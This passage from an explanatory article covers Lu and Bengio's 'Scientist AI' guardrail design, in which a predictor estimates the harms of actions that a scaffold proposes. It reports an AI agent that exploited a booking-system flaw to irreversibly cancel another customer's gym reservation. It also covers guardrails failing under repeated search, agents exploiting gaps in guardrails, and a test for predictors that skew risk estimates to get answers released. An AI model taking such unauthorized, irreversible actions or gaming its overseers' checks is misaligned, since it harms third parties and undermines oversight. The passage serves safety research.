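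Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the agency in the scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. If the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate code would compare these estimates with limits people had set in advance.

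This arrangement has an advantage over a goal encoded in a network's weights, because people can read and change the goal, but the goal can still be a bad one. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. When the man objected, the agent could not undo this. An agent built on Scientist AI might do the same, because an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the cancellation moving him up. To prevent the cancellation, the guardrail would have to count the loss to the other customer as a harm.

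Searching for the best action also makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If a program tries 1,000 harmful plans with independent chances of slipping through, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Neither the predictor nor the guardrail needs a goal for this to happen. Bengio raised the same concern about an agent that learns to exploit gaps in a guardrail, as people do when they trick chatbots into breaking their rules. He proposes using one network for both jobs and training it to avoid areas where its estimates of harm are uncertain. This should help prevent mistakes when the network's uncertainty is high, but it would do less about harmful plans that the network rates as safe with high confidence.

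Bengio said in the interview that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for such an agent. The published theorem covers only the predictor, and LawZero describes agents built on the predictor as a subject of current research.

### Testing the design

Much of the design is still a list of requirements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Lu and Bengio's September 2026 description includes no test results.

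In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. It could also take a larger existing model, train it further with the new objective and data, and measure whether it becomes less deceptive. The second approach is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. LawZero had already found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training makes a model less capable.

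Less deception would be a good result, but honest systems can have goals too. A more direct test for goals would keep the facts the same and change what the Scaffold does with the answers. For example, researchers could tell the predictor that the Scaffold now withholds any answer with more than a 5% risk of harm, instead of 20%. If the predictor's risk estimates for the same answers then fell from just under 20% to just under 5%, it would be trying to get those answers released.
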